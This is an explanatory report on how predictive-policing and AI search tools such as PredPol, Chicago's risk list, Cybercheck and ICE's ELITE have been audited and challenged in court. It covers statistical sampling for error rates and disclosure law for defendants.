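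PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, predicted where crimes would happen each day. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by the technology news organisation The Markup, compared 23,631 of PredPol's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the city's police. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported the right type of crime in that place during a patrol shift of just over 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. The Markup left out 129 places that officers visited, in case a police car had deterred the crime.

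The test was limited because many victims never report a crime. The software also made about 80 predictions a day in a city where police never recorded more than 22 crimes in a day, so on an ordinary day most predictions would have been wrong however good the software was.

The same product looked much better in an earlier experiment. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) reports that in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, crime was almost twice as likely in places the algorithm chose as in places crime analysts chose. Both results can be true because the journalists measured how often predictions came true, while the experimenters measured whether the software did better than the people it might replace.

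An agency needs to know how often an agent gets addresses wrong and how often human researchers get them wrong for the same names. If the agent is wrong 15% of the time and the researchers 25%, going back to human researchers would send officers to more wrong homes.

### Whether staff followed the rules

The Los Angeles review was mostly about Operation LASER, a programme in which police analysts listed "Chronic Offenders" for officers to follow up. Analysts were supposed to give people points, such as five for each recent arrest for a violent crime, and each police area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers. Inspectors visited eight areas and found that two didn't use the points and five accepted informal suggestions from officers. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had zero points. Among those with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

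The database also contains rare evidence of how often police find the people they look for. About a fifth of its 2,250 entries described officers trying to check on or contact someone on the list, and in about 70% of those cases they couldn't find the person. Someone who is out when officers call may still live at the address, so the 70% doesn't measure how often addresses were wrong.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. By 2018 it covered almost 400,000 people, all of whom police had arrested at least once. The Chicago Office of Inspector General reported in its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) that every officer could see the scores, whether or not their job required it, and that nobody monitored how officers used them. Police staff said no outside agency had access, but the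 county sheriff's office had been using the scores under a 2015 agreement. One district commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, while police had confirmed 16.3% as members.

Auditors can check compliance much faster when the software keeps a log. Flock's plate-reader network records who ran each search, when, and the reason the officer entered. In May 2025, 404 Media reported on a log that researchers had obtained from police in Danville, Illinois, through a public-records request. The log contained more than 4,000 searches by local and state police that appeared to be for federal agencies or to concern immigration. Evanston ended its Flock contract after the Illinois state audit that August. In early 2026, police in Mountain View, California, reported that outside agencies, including federal ones, had searched the city's data without the department's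 permission.

Reviews like these produce only a minimum count of searches made for a given purpose, because an officer who enters "investigation" as the reason doesn't reveal whether the search was about a robbery or a deportation. An agent's log would record its queries automatically, but a person would still have to state truthfully why a name was on the agent's search list.

### Effects on people and on crime

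*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, evaluated the first version of Chicago's list, which police tried out in 2013 on 426 people. It compared those people with similar people who were not on the list, and also looked at gun violence across the city. According to Fortune (2016), people on the list were no less likely to become victims but more likely to be arrested for gun violence, and the programme had no effect on citywide crime. Police seem to have used a list meant for prevention to find suspects after a shooting. One of the researchers blamed the way police carried out the programme more than the idea of prediction.

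An audit of a program's effects also needs reliable records of what police did. LASER sent extra patrols to small zones, where violent crime fell 5% between 2017 and 2018, compared with 4% outside the zones. But three zones included police buildings, so cars parked there counted as patrols. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General estimated that these cars contributed up to a third of all recorded patrol time. For PredPol, one tracking system recorded that officers spent 3,877 hours at predicted locations in one police area, while another recorded 901 hours for the same area.

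The company that helped design LASER credited the programme with cutting homicides by 56% in the first area to use it, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The inspectors knew of no later studies in that area or any other. The company earned about $413,000 from its LASER contract. Its claim may be right, but an agency shouldn't rely on a partner's evaluation of a programme the partner helped design.

Averages can hide which groups a tool affects most. The Markup (2021) investigated 38 places that used PredPol and found that the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had larger shares of Black and Latino residents than the surrounding jurisdictions. An address-finding agent could be biased differently, for example by making more mistakes about people with common surnames, who seem to match more records.

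Software can also influence officers who aren't responding to a particular result. The Chicago inspectors read a random sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match a specific alert. Many mentioned how often alerts occurred in the area. The inspectors concluded that the technology had changed how some officers saw and treated people there. A map that shows dozens of possible targets on one street could have the same effect on ICE officers.

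Complaints are a poor measure of harm because people may not know they have been listed. The Los Angeles inspectors found only one complaint that seemed to arise from someone's place on the offender list, but four of the eight areas they visited never sent letters telling people they were on it.

### What ended the programmes

The LASER audit seems to have mattered most. Police had stopped using the programme's offender database in August 2018, after public criticism but before the inspectors published their findings in March 2019. Police commissioners questioned the programme at a meeting in April, and the police chief ended the rest of it the next day. A police spokesman called the data "inconsistent" (Los Angeles Times, *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders*, 2019). Protesters had also been demanding an end to the programme, so its closure can't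 be credited to the audit alone.

Los Angeles police kept using PredPol for another year. BuzzFeed News reported that they dropped it in April 2020 and cited a pandemic budget freeze, while activists credited their own campaign. The inspectors had noted in 2019 that the department was getting the software free, so cost is a slightly odd explanation, although the department might have had to pay under a new contract.

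Chicago police kept using later versions of their list for three more years after the RAND evaluation. They ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant expired. They had made no plan to pay for it themselves and hadn't obtained the model from the university that built it. The city's inspectors published their criticism in January 2020, after the programme had ended.

Plainfield had also stopped using PredPol before the journalists published. A police captain told The Markup that the department had rarely used it, if at all. The first annual subscription cost $20,500, which the captain thought would have been better spent on a youth mentoring scheme.

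Whether Chicago kept ShotSpotter depended mostly on elections. The city had extended the contract eight months before the inspectors' report, which made no recommendations. While running for mayor in 2023, Brandon Johnson promised to end the contract, and in February 2024 he announced that he would, according to WTTW News' *Mayor Brandon Johnson Cancels ShotSpotter Contract, Fulfilling Major Campaign Promise*. He cited the system's unreliability and the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom an officer shot while responding to an alert. Police Magazine's *Mayor Ends Chicago's Use of ShotSpotter* (2024) reported that the council voted to keep the system but Johnson vetoed the measure. The alerts stopped that September.

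In 2025, Chicago's first full year without gunshot detection sensors, homicides fell by about 29% citywide and 32% in the neighbourhoods that had had them, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). The drop weakens the argument that the city needed the sensors to reduce killings, but it doesn't prove that they were useless, because many things affect homicides.

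Chicago voters still overwhelmingly supported bringing back gunshot detection technology in a November 2026 referendum, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The city council then gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract to replace ShotSpotter or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). By then the city was preparing to test a new system in six police districts and had promised to check vendors' claims independently.

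Flock's logs had quicker consequences than findings about accuracy in some cities, where evidence of searches by outside agencies helped opponents end contracts. Residents objected to these searches whether or not the cameras read plates correctly. Officials seem more willing to tolerate a low accuracy rate, especially when police support the product.

### What auditors need

These audits were possible because the software stayed the same long enough to study, and auditors could get the data, count the results, and compare them with an outcome. An address-finding agent meets some of these conditions better than others.

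Stability, meaning that the software doesn't change during an audit, is the hardest requirement to meet. The journalists who studied predictions for Plainfield avoided this problem because they had the original predictions and didn't need to run the software again. The Markup also published its code and data so that others could repeat the analysis. Saved logs would let auditors study an agent's past searches in the same way, but the results might not apply to the version in use by the time the audit ended.

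Counting an agent's results is easier. The hypothetical batch produced 8,000 addresses, and each one either is the person's current home or isn't. Searches of associates are harder to count because there is no obvious right number of relatives to search. Results from a conversational assistant like the one ICE plans to buy from Pen-Link would be even harder to count, because one answer might contain several claims and a vague summary.

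Auditors can check a home address more reliably than a crime forecast. A patrol may prevent the crime it was sent to find, but a person's residence usually exists whether or not police go there. Someone still has to establish where the person lives, and an entry of "verified" is not enough evidence on its own.

How much data auditors can get depends on who they are. Chicago's inspectors had authority under city law, and the Los Angeles police commission ordered its inspectors to investigate. The Markup, a news organization, found PredPol's predictions on an unprotected server that was later closed to the public. It then asked 38 police departments where their officers had patrolled, and only Plainfield provided more than a day of data.

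The DHS inspector general and the Government Accountability Office could examine ICE, but a city inspector has no power over it. Much of the evidence would belong to ICE's contractors and their data suppliers, so auditors would depend on the contract for access to the logs and broker records.

### An audit of the 8,000 addresses

An auditor doesn't have to check every address to estimate the error rate. A random sample is enough, provided that each of the 8,000 addresses has the same chance of selection and the vendor doesn't do the selecting. The usual formula for the sample size is:

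n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error the auditor will accept, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. If auditors repeated the audit many times at that confidence level, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would include the true rate. For an expected error rate of 15% and a margin of three percentage points, the formula gives a sample of 545 addresses.

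The cost rises quickly as the margin shrinks. The last column assumes ICE's three hours per normal-priority lead.

| Margin of error | Addresses to check | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 196 | 588 |
| 3 points | 545 | 1,635 |
| 2 points | 1,225 | 3,675 |

The size of the batch hardly affects precision, so a random sample of 545 would work almost as well for ICE's full docket of 1.5 million cases, as long as the same system had processed all of them.

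To check a sampled address, an investigator should search for the person without seeing the agent's answer, which could bias the search. If the investigator finds a different address, someone could watch both buildings from the street. Auditors should also watch some addresses on which the two searches agree, because both may have relied on the same outdated broker record. These checks don't require officers to knock on the door of a family who may have nothing to do with the case.

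Some cases will remain unresolved, and the auditor should report them. Suppose 400 of the 545 addresses are right, 75 are wrong and 70 are unresolved. The error rate in the sample is between 13.8%, if all the unresolved addresses are right, and 26.6%, if they are all wrong. An auditor who dropped the unresolved addresses would report 15.8% and hide most of the uncertainty.

Auditors would need a sample with enough people who have common surnames to test whether the agent does worse with them. If they checked 200 people with common surnames and 200 without, and found error rates of 20% and 10%, the difference would be ten percentage points, give or take about seven. That would be good evidence of a real gap, though not of its exact size.

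To check compliance, software could scan all 10,000 logs for searches of forbidden databases. People would have to judge less clear-cut questions, such as whether the agent had a good reason to look up a relative. If they examined 300 randomly chosen searches of relatives and found none improper, they could be fairly confident that less than about 1% of all such searches were improper. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no improper searches only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding one improper search in the sample would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. Even a rate just under 1% would mean almost 40 improper searches if the agent had looked up relatives 4,000 times.

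An audit of an agent's effects needs a comparison group. The agency could randomly assign 5,000 names to the agent and 5,000 to human researchers, then count how many people each group found, how many wrong homes officers visited, and how many relatives each group investigated. RAND's researchers had to look for comparable people after the fact because Chicago police had filled the list with the people they considered at highest risk. An agency can avoid that problem by planning its audit before the first search.

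### Why arrests are the wrong sample

Checking only the leads that ended in an arrest could make the agent look more accurate than it is. An agency might choose those leads because officers have already documented them, but officers can't arrest someone who isn't at the address, so the sample would leave out the wrong addresses. If a batch contained 1,200 wrong addresses and officers arrested 900 people at other addresses the agent supplied, the audit would cover only those 900, and almost all of them would look correct.

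An audit that measures an agent's accuracy only from visits that ended in an arrest can overstate it, because the sample omits visits where the agent gave a wrong address and officers arrested no one. This is a form of selection bias. Counting every visit without an arrest as a mistake would understate accuracy, since some people will be at work when officers come to the right address.

Including all visits and carefully recording who lives at each address would improve the audit, but it could still understate the error rate if officers chose addresses by confidence score. Suppose they visited only the 2,000 highest-scoring addresses in a batch of 8,000, and 100 were wrong. The auditor would calculate an error rate of 5%. If 1,100 of the other 6,000 addresses were also wrong, the rate for the whole batch would be 15%. Officers who later worked their way down the list would make far more mistakes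 than the audit led them to expect.

A list can also help cause the arrests it appears to predict. Chicago police used their list to look for suspects, so the higher arrest rate among people on it didn't show that the scores were accurate. Similarly, if an agent recommended watching a family more closely, the extra surveillance would probably produce more records about them, and auditors might later mistake those records for evidence that the recommendation was right.

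### When an update overtakes the audit

When RAND published its evaluation of version 1 of Chicago's list, police announced that they were already using version 5. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5. Police could dismiss the published results as out of date without evidence that the newer versions worked better.

Audits would go out of date faster with agents. Four investigators working seven hours a day would need almost 12 weeks to check 545 addresses. If the vendor updated the agent every two weeks, the vendor would release about six new versions before they finished.

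An audit that combines results from different versions of an agent can also report an error rate that is wrong for all of them. Suppose three-quarters of the sampled addresses came from an old version that was wrong 10% of the time, and a quarter came from a new version that was wrong 30% of the time. The auditor would report an average error rate of 15%, as the agency expected, even though the new version, the one in use, was wrong twice as often.

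Auditors should report the version and dates that each result covers. The agency could use the hidden test of known addresses for routine updates and save the full random sample for major changes or an annual check. It would have to replace some of the test names each time, because a vendor that learned them could improve its score without making the agent better at finding anyone else. An agent could also become less accurate without any change to its model if a data broker stopped updating its utility records.

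## Discovery in criminal cases

Discovery gives a criminal defendant's lawyer a way to find out what an AI agent did in the defendant's case. The defendant needs this information even if an audit has measured how often the agent is wrong. Defence lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes that police and vendors missed, and a judge can let them question the people responsible under oath.

### What a defendant can obtain

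Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors have had to disclose evidence that helps the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment, including evidence that makes a prosecution witness less believable. Suppose an agent's records show a robbery suspect's car near the shop, but also show the same plate 40 miles away five minutes later. One of the cameras probably misread a plate, and the defence should be told. But prosecutors first decide what would help the defence, and they may not know about results that the agent ranked last.

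Discovery rules vary by state, but they often require prosecutors to disclose more than *Brady* does. New Jersey defendants can obtain almost anything relevant that the state has gathered. But Fasciale (2026) wrote for the state's supreme court in *State v. Tybear Miles* that they can't use discovery for an "unfocused, haphazard search for evidence".

A prosecutor can't hand over records that a vendor never gave to police, so the defence may need a subpoena ordering the vendor to produce them. In federal court, a lawyer who wants documents from a third party before trial generally has to show that the request is specific and that the documents are relevant and admissible. It is hard to make a specific request without knowing what the AI agent recorded.

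If prosecutors want an expert to present a technical result to a jury, the defence can ask for a reliability hearing first. Federal courts and most states use the *Daubert* standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. The judge considers whether anyone has tested the method, how often it makes mistakes, whether other experts have reviewed it, and how widely they accept it. Some states still use the older *Frye* standard, under which the judge mainly considers whether experts in the field generally accept the method. Under both standards, the side offering the evidence has to justify it.

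When the defence asks for source code, vendors often claim that their methods are trade secrets. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*, which summarises reporting by Business Insider and NBC News, notes that prosecutors often don't have the code either. A local judge who may know little about software then has to decide whether the defence can see it. Vendors have a legitimate worry that a rival could use the code to copy their product, but judges can address this with a protective order that limits who sees the code and what they may do with it.

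### Cybercheck

The closest precedent for an AI agent's search in a criminal trial is Cybercheck, a product of the Canadian company Global Intelligence. Police could buy a search for as little as $309, according to Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024). An officer entered basic details of a case, and the system returned a report identifying a suspect and giving the person's current or past location. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that no human intervened between those two steps.

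Mosher said Cybercheck used more than 700 algorithms to search public information. It supposedly collected a person's names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers into a "cyber profile", then found wireless networks the profile had come into contact with. In November 2022 he testified that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches since 2017. According to The Week's summary of NBC News reporting, nearly 300 agencies had used Cybercheck in nearly 8,000 cases by 2023. One case can involve several searches, which could explain why there were fewer cases than searches, but the total number of agencies should not have fallen.

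The best-documented case began on 2 August 2020, when two gunmen in Akron, Ohio, fired at a family arriving home and killed a 20-month-old boy. Police suspected Phillip Mendoza, but warrants for phone-location data from Sprint and Google produced nothing that put him there. Two years later, a three-page Cybercheck report placed his cyber profile near the house, in contact with two wireless devices, and gave its accuracy as 93.13%.

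His lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report covered the wrong day. A police employee had apparently entered 20 August instead of 2 August. Cybercheck then produced a second report with the correct date. Everything else was identical, including the devices, the time of day and the 93.13% figure.

Global Intelligence stood by both reports and told Wired that it was "not uncommon" to find the same profile and device at a location on different dates. That could be true of someone who visits a house regularly, but a forensics company that reviewed the evidence considered it implausible that the same routers had picked up the same number of contacts at the same time on two different days. The accuracy scores in the two reports also matched to two decimal places, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the score measured anything about the night of the shooting.

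Nobody could settle the question by looking at the underlying data, because Cybercheck hadn't kept it. Mosher testified that the system didn't record where it found its information, how it connected one item to another or how it calculated accuracy. It also discarded information that might contradict a report. He said keeping everything would take zettabytes of storage (a zettabyte is about a trillion gigabytes). But to support a report, the company needed to keep only the pages behind it.

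Mosher also argued that a skilled investigator could find the same results independently. Experts at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, doubted this after reviewing some reports for Wired. They said that to learn when a device contacted a Wi-Fi network, someone has to intercept the signal or get access to the device or the network's logs, none of which is public.

Malarcik subpoenaed Mosher, hired a forensics expert and asked for a *Daubert* hearing. Two days before the hearing, prosecutors decided not to use the Cybercheck evidence. They later withdrew reports in three other cases, which involved four men accused of murder. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and received a sentence of at least 15 years.

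In Midland County, Texas, a Cybercheck report connected a murder suspect, Sergio Cerna, to a wireless printer near where police found the victim's body. The judge began a *Daubert* hearing in January 2024, but the prosecutor withdrew the report before the defence could cross-examine Mosher. Nobody could find the printer. A jury convicted Cerna anyway, and he received a life sentence.

In Boulder County, Colorado, the defence investigated Mosher, who had told the court that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian child-abuse cases. Canadian prosecutors replied that he had never testified in one of them, in which the defendant, a relative of his, had pleaded guilty, and that nobody had been charged in the other. The Boulder prosecutors dropped their case. Global Intelligence called the matter a misunderstanding.

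A New York judge excluded Cybercheck evidence in 2023 because prosecutors hadn't shown that it was reliable or well accepted. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reports that state police cited the system that year in a criminal complaint over a 2003 murder, although they knew that local prosecutors had concerns about it. The special prosecutor said she had not relied on it.

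Two Ohio men, Adarus Black and Salah Mahdi, went to trial without challenging the reports. Juries convicted both of murder, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. Prosecutors say that in the cases that went to trial, detectives had found some of the same things Cybercheck did. But The Week reports that jurors in Black's case later said they would not have convicted him without Mosher and his report.

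Ohio judges in the murder cases of four other defendants refused to admit Cybercheck reports unless the company let the defence see its source code. Prosecutors appealed several of these decisions. In September 2024 an appeals court ruled that excluding the reports had been a mistake, for reasons unrelated to whether the technology worked. The ruling weakened the threat of exclusion as a way to make the company disclose its code.

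By then Cybercheck was losing customers over the accuracy of its results. Mosher had testified that only one of about 2,900 searches since January 2021 had given a wrong location, but several police agencies described much worse results. Ohio's state investigators paid $30,000 to try Cybercheck and submitted more than a dozen cases. In one, an email provider told them that an email address in Cybercheck's report had never existed. They decided not to buy again. The sheriff's office in Summit County, which includes Akron, opened an investigation into whether Mosher had lied under oath. The county's prosecutors began asking other companies whether they could do the same kind of search.

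The defence lawyers succeeded mostly by comparing two reports, checking a résumé and asking for a hearing, and none of them seems to have seen the code that Mosher described. But Wired found only 13 cases in which prosecutors planned to use a Cybercheck report at trial, or about one for every 1,800 searches the company claimed. Even if Wired missed many cases, no defence lawyer ever examined the great majority of Cybercheck's searches.

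Even a lead that appears correct may be unusable without a record of the evidence behind it. Police in South Elgin, Illinois, were looking for an abducted girl when Cybercheck placed her and her mother in Oregon. The system had no evidence to support the claim, so the sergeant couldn't use it to get a search warrant. A shop employee in North Carolina recognised the mother in 2023, and police learned that the two had been living in Oregon until a few months earlier.

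### When courts order source code

Cybercheck's lawyers and customers were arguing about a kind of secrecy that courts had already considered for other software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court reviewed a six-year sentence from a judge who had seen Eric Loomis's score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company kept its calculation secret. The court rejected his argument, noting that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It required written warnings about the program's limits in future cases.

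New Jersey's courts have been more willing to order disclosure. *State v. Pickett* (2021) concerned TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixtures of DNA from several people. The appeals court set out a two-step test. The side that wants secrecy must first show good cause for it. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for the information, and the judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; how a protective order could protect the company; and any other relevant facts.

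In 2023, an appeals court ordered the disclosure of all 13 items that Francisco Arteaga had requested about the facial recognition search used to identify him as a robbery suspect. New York police had run the search to help New Jersey detectives. The items included the source code, error rates, the original and edited photographs, the full list of possible matches, and the analyst's notes and qualifications. Arteaga had supported his request with a detailed statement from an expert explaining why he needed them.

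| Case | Software and its role | What the defendant wanted | What the court ordered | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* (2016) | Risk score that a judge considered at sentencing | A new sentence without the secret score | Warnings with future scores, but no disclosure | He could check the information behind the score, and the judge had other reasons |
| *Pickett* (2021) | DNA analysis that prosecutors planned to use at trial | Source code and development records | Both, under a protective order | The defence needed them to test whether new software was reliable |
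| *Arteaga* (2023) | Facial recognition that led police to a suspect | 13 items, including source code | All 13 | An expert had explained why the defence needed them |
| *Miles* (2026) | Facial recognition that helped police identify a suspect | The same 13 items | Basic facts about the tool and how police used it, but no source code yet | The defence had not shown that it needed the code |

In *Miles*, a trial judge had ordered disclosure of the items on the *Arteaga* list without asking whether this defendant needed the same items. Tybear Miles faced a murder charge over a 2021 shooting in Jersey City. An informant had given police a nickname and an Instagram account, and officers ran the profile picture through facial recognition. Miles's sister and former girlfriend later identified him in images from nearby cameras, but no witness identified him as the gunman.

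Prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they wouldn't mention it at trial. In June 2026 New Jersey's supreme court unanimously disagreed. Justice Fasciale said the information could help Miles question the later identifications, criticise the police investigation and suggest that someone else committed the crime. One search had ranked him only eighth out of ten possible matches. Another had returned five different pictures of him as its top five matches. The state police had no record of either search, so it was unclear who had run them.

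The court said that a fair trial will usually require at least this kind of basic information, and it left Miles free to ask for the code later. His lawyer had told the judges that he didn't know how useful the code would be. The ruling binds only New Jersey's courts, but it counters the usual argument that nobody needs to explain a lead that prosecutors won't use as evidence.

### Proposed Rule 707

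Federal rule-makers have considered extending the standard for expert testimony to AI evidence. That standard, Federal Rule of Evidence 702, requires enough facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. But a party may offer a machine's output without calling an expert. The draft of Rule 707 released for public comment in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's requirements to such output if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

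In May 2026 the advisory committee on evidence rules decided not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is now more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned a small conference on the proposal for the autumn. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis.

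The Cybercheck cases give that objection some support. Mosher testified about the reports himself, so Black's and Mahdi's lawyers could have used the ordinary rules for experts, but they didn't. Rule 707 would be more useful if a prosecutor gave jurors a printout with an address and a score of 91 and called no expert to explain it. The rule would apply only in federal courts unless states copied it, and it wouldn't cover an address that led police to a suspect but never appeared at trial.

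### Leads that never reach a courtroom

Miles knew that police had run his picture through facial recognition, but many defendants never find out about such searches. A 2024 Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 criminal cases in 15 states found that officials routinely failed to tell defendants about them, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

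Police have also deliberately kept location tools secret. A cell-site simulator, often called a Stingray, imitates a phone tower so that nearby phones connect to it and can be located. The FBI required local police to sign secrecy agreements before they could use one, and some agreements let the FBI ask for a case to be dropped to avoid disclosure. Florida police emails that became public in 2014 described a practice of telling courts that a "confidential source" had revealed a suspect's location.

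Lawyers could challenge the devices once they knew about them. Federal and local agencies adopted warrant requirements. Cushing, a writer for the technology blog Techdirt, considers these requirements the biggest reason the devices are used less. In July 2026 he reported on a court that had stopped federal officers from running one for a month. So disclosure led to limits, but only after police had used the devices for years.

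Police in a Cleveland murder case used facial recognition to find a suspect but left it out of their warrant application. In February 2024, street cameras recorded a man shooting another man and running towards an apartment building. Six days later, a detective watching live video saw someone with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk leave the same area and go to a shop. Police sent pictures from the shop to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview AI, a facial-recognition service. The centre suggested Qeyeon Tolbert as a possible match, and detectives learned that he was on parole and that his address was Apartment 1.

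The detective told a judge that police had "received an identification" from the centre. He didn't mention facial recognition, or the printed warning that results were only investigative leads. The judge signed the warrant, and officers found a gun and clothing in the apartment.

In January 2025 another judge excluded all the evidence from the search. Prosecutors appealed, telling the court that the decision had "destroyed any reasonable possibility" of convicting Tolbert, as The Record reported. In *State v. Tolbert*, Calabrese (2025) reversed the decision that September and sent the case back because the trial judge hadn't decided whether the detective had knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, whether the rest of the application would have justified the search without it, or whether the detective had hidden an important inference. The trial court excluded the evidence again, and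 prosecutors appealed again. In April 2026 the ACLU and other groups filed their brief in Tolbert's support.

The brief argues that the "identification" was the only thing in the application connecting the man in the video to Apartment 1. Prosecutors reply that the man used a door that opens directly into that apartment, but the detective didn't tell the judge this. Tolbert got no hearing on Clearview's reliability because prosecutors said they wouldn't use the match at trial. The match helped police get into his home, but its accuracy received less scrutiny than it would have if prosecutors had planned to present it to a jury.

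Ohio's rule on hidden inferences could be very useful against an AI agent. According to Calabrese, a judge deciding on a warrant must have a chance to test an inference that is directly relevant and requires complicated reasoning. In the invented case of Mark Doyle, an officer might write that "database records show he lives at 57 Hill Street" when the records showed only that his sister's car was often there and the agent inferred the rest. A judge who knew that would probably refuse to let police search the house for evidence against him.

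Officers can avoid much of this disclosure by rebuilding a case from other sources. If an AI agent suggests that a man lives on Park Street, an officer can watch the building, see him come out, and mention only that observation in a report. The report would be true, but the defence wouldn't know to ask about the agent. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had been passing on secret tips and instructing officers to hide where their investigations had begun.

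A case can also continue on other evidence after the defence gets a facial recognition match excluded. In a Minnesota burglary case whose ruling is attached to the ACLU brief, an analyst ran a suspect's picture through facial recognition, received 20 booking photos, chose Gerald Archambault by eye and didn't keep the results. In September 2024 the judge found the technology and the process unreliable and excluded the match. But someone had separately named Archambault in a tip, and the judge ruled that this was enough for the case to continue. That is fair if the tip was independent of the match, which only good records can establish.

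Most cases end before a contested hearing. In 2012 the Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas accounted for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions. In 2002 it had ruled that the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose evidence for challenging witnesses before a plea agreement. Suppose local police used the batch of 10,000 names to make 900 arrests, all ending in convictions. At the state rate, 54 of those convictions would follow a trial. If police disclosed using the agent in half of those cases, 27 defendants would go to trial knowing that software had helped find them.

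Most of the others arguably don't need to know. How police found a man usually has no bearing on whether he committed a robbery two years earlier. Courts generally won't dismiss charges just because an arrest was unlawful, although they may exclude evidence that police found during it. Mark Doyle also couldn't normally object to the agent's search of his sister's records, because the Fourth Amendment protects the person whose privacy the search invaded.

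The agent's search matters much more if prosecutors use a location to place someone at a crime, as they did with Cybercheck, if police use an address to justify searching a home, or if the agent may have confused two people with the same name. A defendant can't tell whether any of these applies without learning that police used an agent. Police could disclose that in one sentence of the arrest report, with a reference number for the search. New Jersey's attorney general, who opposed broader disclosure in the *Miles* case, agreed that police should reveal basic information about how they had used facial recognition.

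### What to disclose about an agent

Lawyers facing secret software have usually asked for its source code, but an AI agent's code may explain very little. The program that runs an agent can be short because the language model makes most of the decisions. The choice between Park Street and Hill Street happens inside the model, in billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules.

Malarcik said that experts in one Cybercheck case saw only a couple of hundred lines of code, which looked suspicious for a product that supposedly had a million. The vendor of an AI agent, however, might have written only a couple of hundred lines. Even if a judge ordered the vendor to disclose its code and the vendor fully complied, the defence would still not know why the agent chose one address over another.

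The *Arteaga* list is a better model, because most of its items concern what police put into the system and what came out. A defendant whose case depends on an agent's search should receive:

- the full action log, including the addresses the agent ranked last and the reviewer's decision
- the vendor's standing instructions to the agent
- error rates for that version, with the method of measuring them and any known problems
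- a chance for a defence expert to run the same version on the saved records

The last item would give lawyers much of what they hope to learn from source code, because the expert could change a record and see whether the answer changed. If the vendor no longer has that version of the model, perhaps because it rented the model from another company, the expert will have to rely on the log.

Source code can still matter. If the confidence score comes from an ordinary formula, the code will contain it. If the log shows that a search returned a lease but the agent never received it, the fault is probably in the code. The approach in *Miles* works well here because a defendant can use the basic records to identify a specific problem, then request the relevant part of the code.

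A complete log would also reveal private details about other people. If police used an agent to find a man accused of beating his former partner, the log might contain her new address. The judge should be able to remove such details or let the defence lawyer see them without showing the client.

Many defendants rely on public defenders, who may have a few hours for a case and no budget for an expert to test the software. An independent laboratory could test each major version of an agent once and give the results to every defence lawyer who needed them, which would cost far less than repeating the tests in each case.

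Even generous discovery would not help most of the people in the batch. A family at a wrong address has no criminal case, and neither does a sister whose car the agent followed. People whom ICE arrests for deportation usually go to immigration court, where criminal discovery rules don't apply.

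## Civil lawsuits and public-records suits

In a criminal case, prosecutors can often stop questions about software by dropping the evidence it produced, as they did with several Cybercheck reports. A civil lawsuit is harder to end because the plaintiff decides what it is about. The plaintiff can ask about officers' everyday practices, and a judge can make officers answer under oath and order the agency to change what it does. Agencies sometimes settle to avoid a trial, and a settlement can rewrite a policy in more detail than a judge would.

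### What officers said about ELITE

On 30 October 2025, ICE officers in Woodburn, Oregon, arrested a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A- and took her the same day to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington. Her lawyers filed a habeas corpus petition, which asks a judge to decide whether the government is holding someone lawfully. ICE released her within four days, but Judge Mustafa Kasubhai continued the case and ordered the officers involved in her arrest to testify. Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, a copy of the court's docket, lists nine government witnesses over two days in December.

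An officer called J.B. in the records compared ELITE, ICE's map of possible targets, to Google Maps. J.B. said officers use it to find places where many of these people live close together, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*, which drew on a transcript the outlet had bought. Officers wouldn't go to a house with a single pin on the map if there was only about a 10% chance that the person lived there.

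ELITE can be useful to officers even if most of its addresses are wrong, because many pins can fall in one place. Suppose an apartment complex has 20 pins, each with a 10% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 people lives there. Officers could then have a good reason to visit the complex but very little reason to suspect any particular resident.

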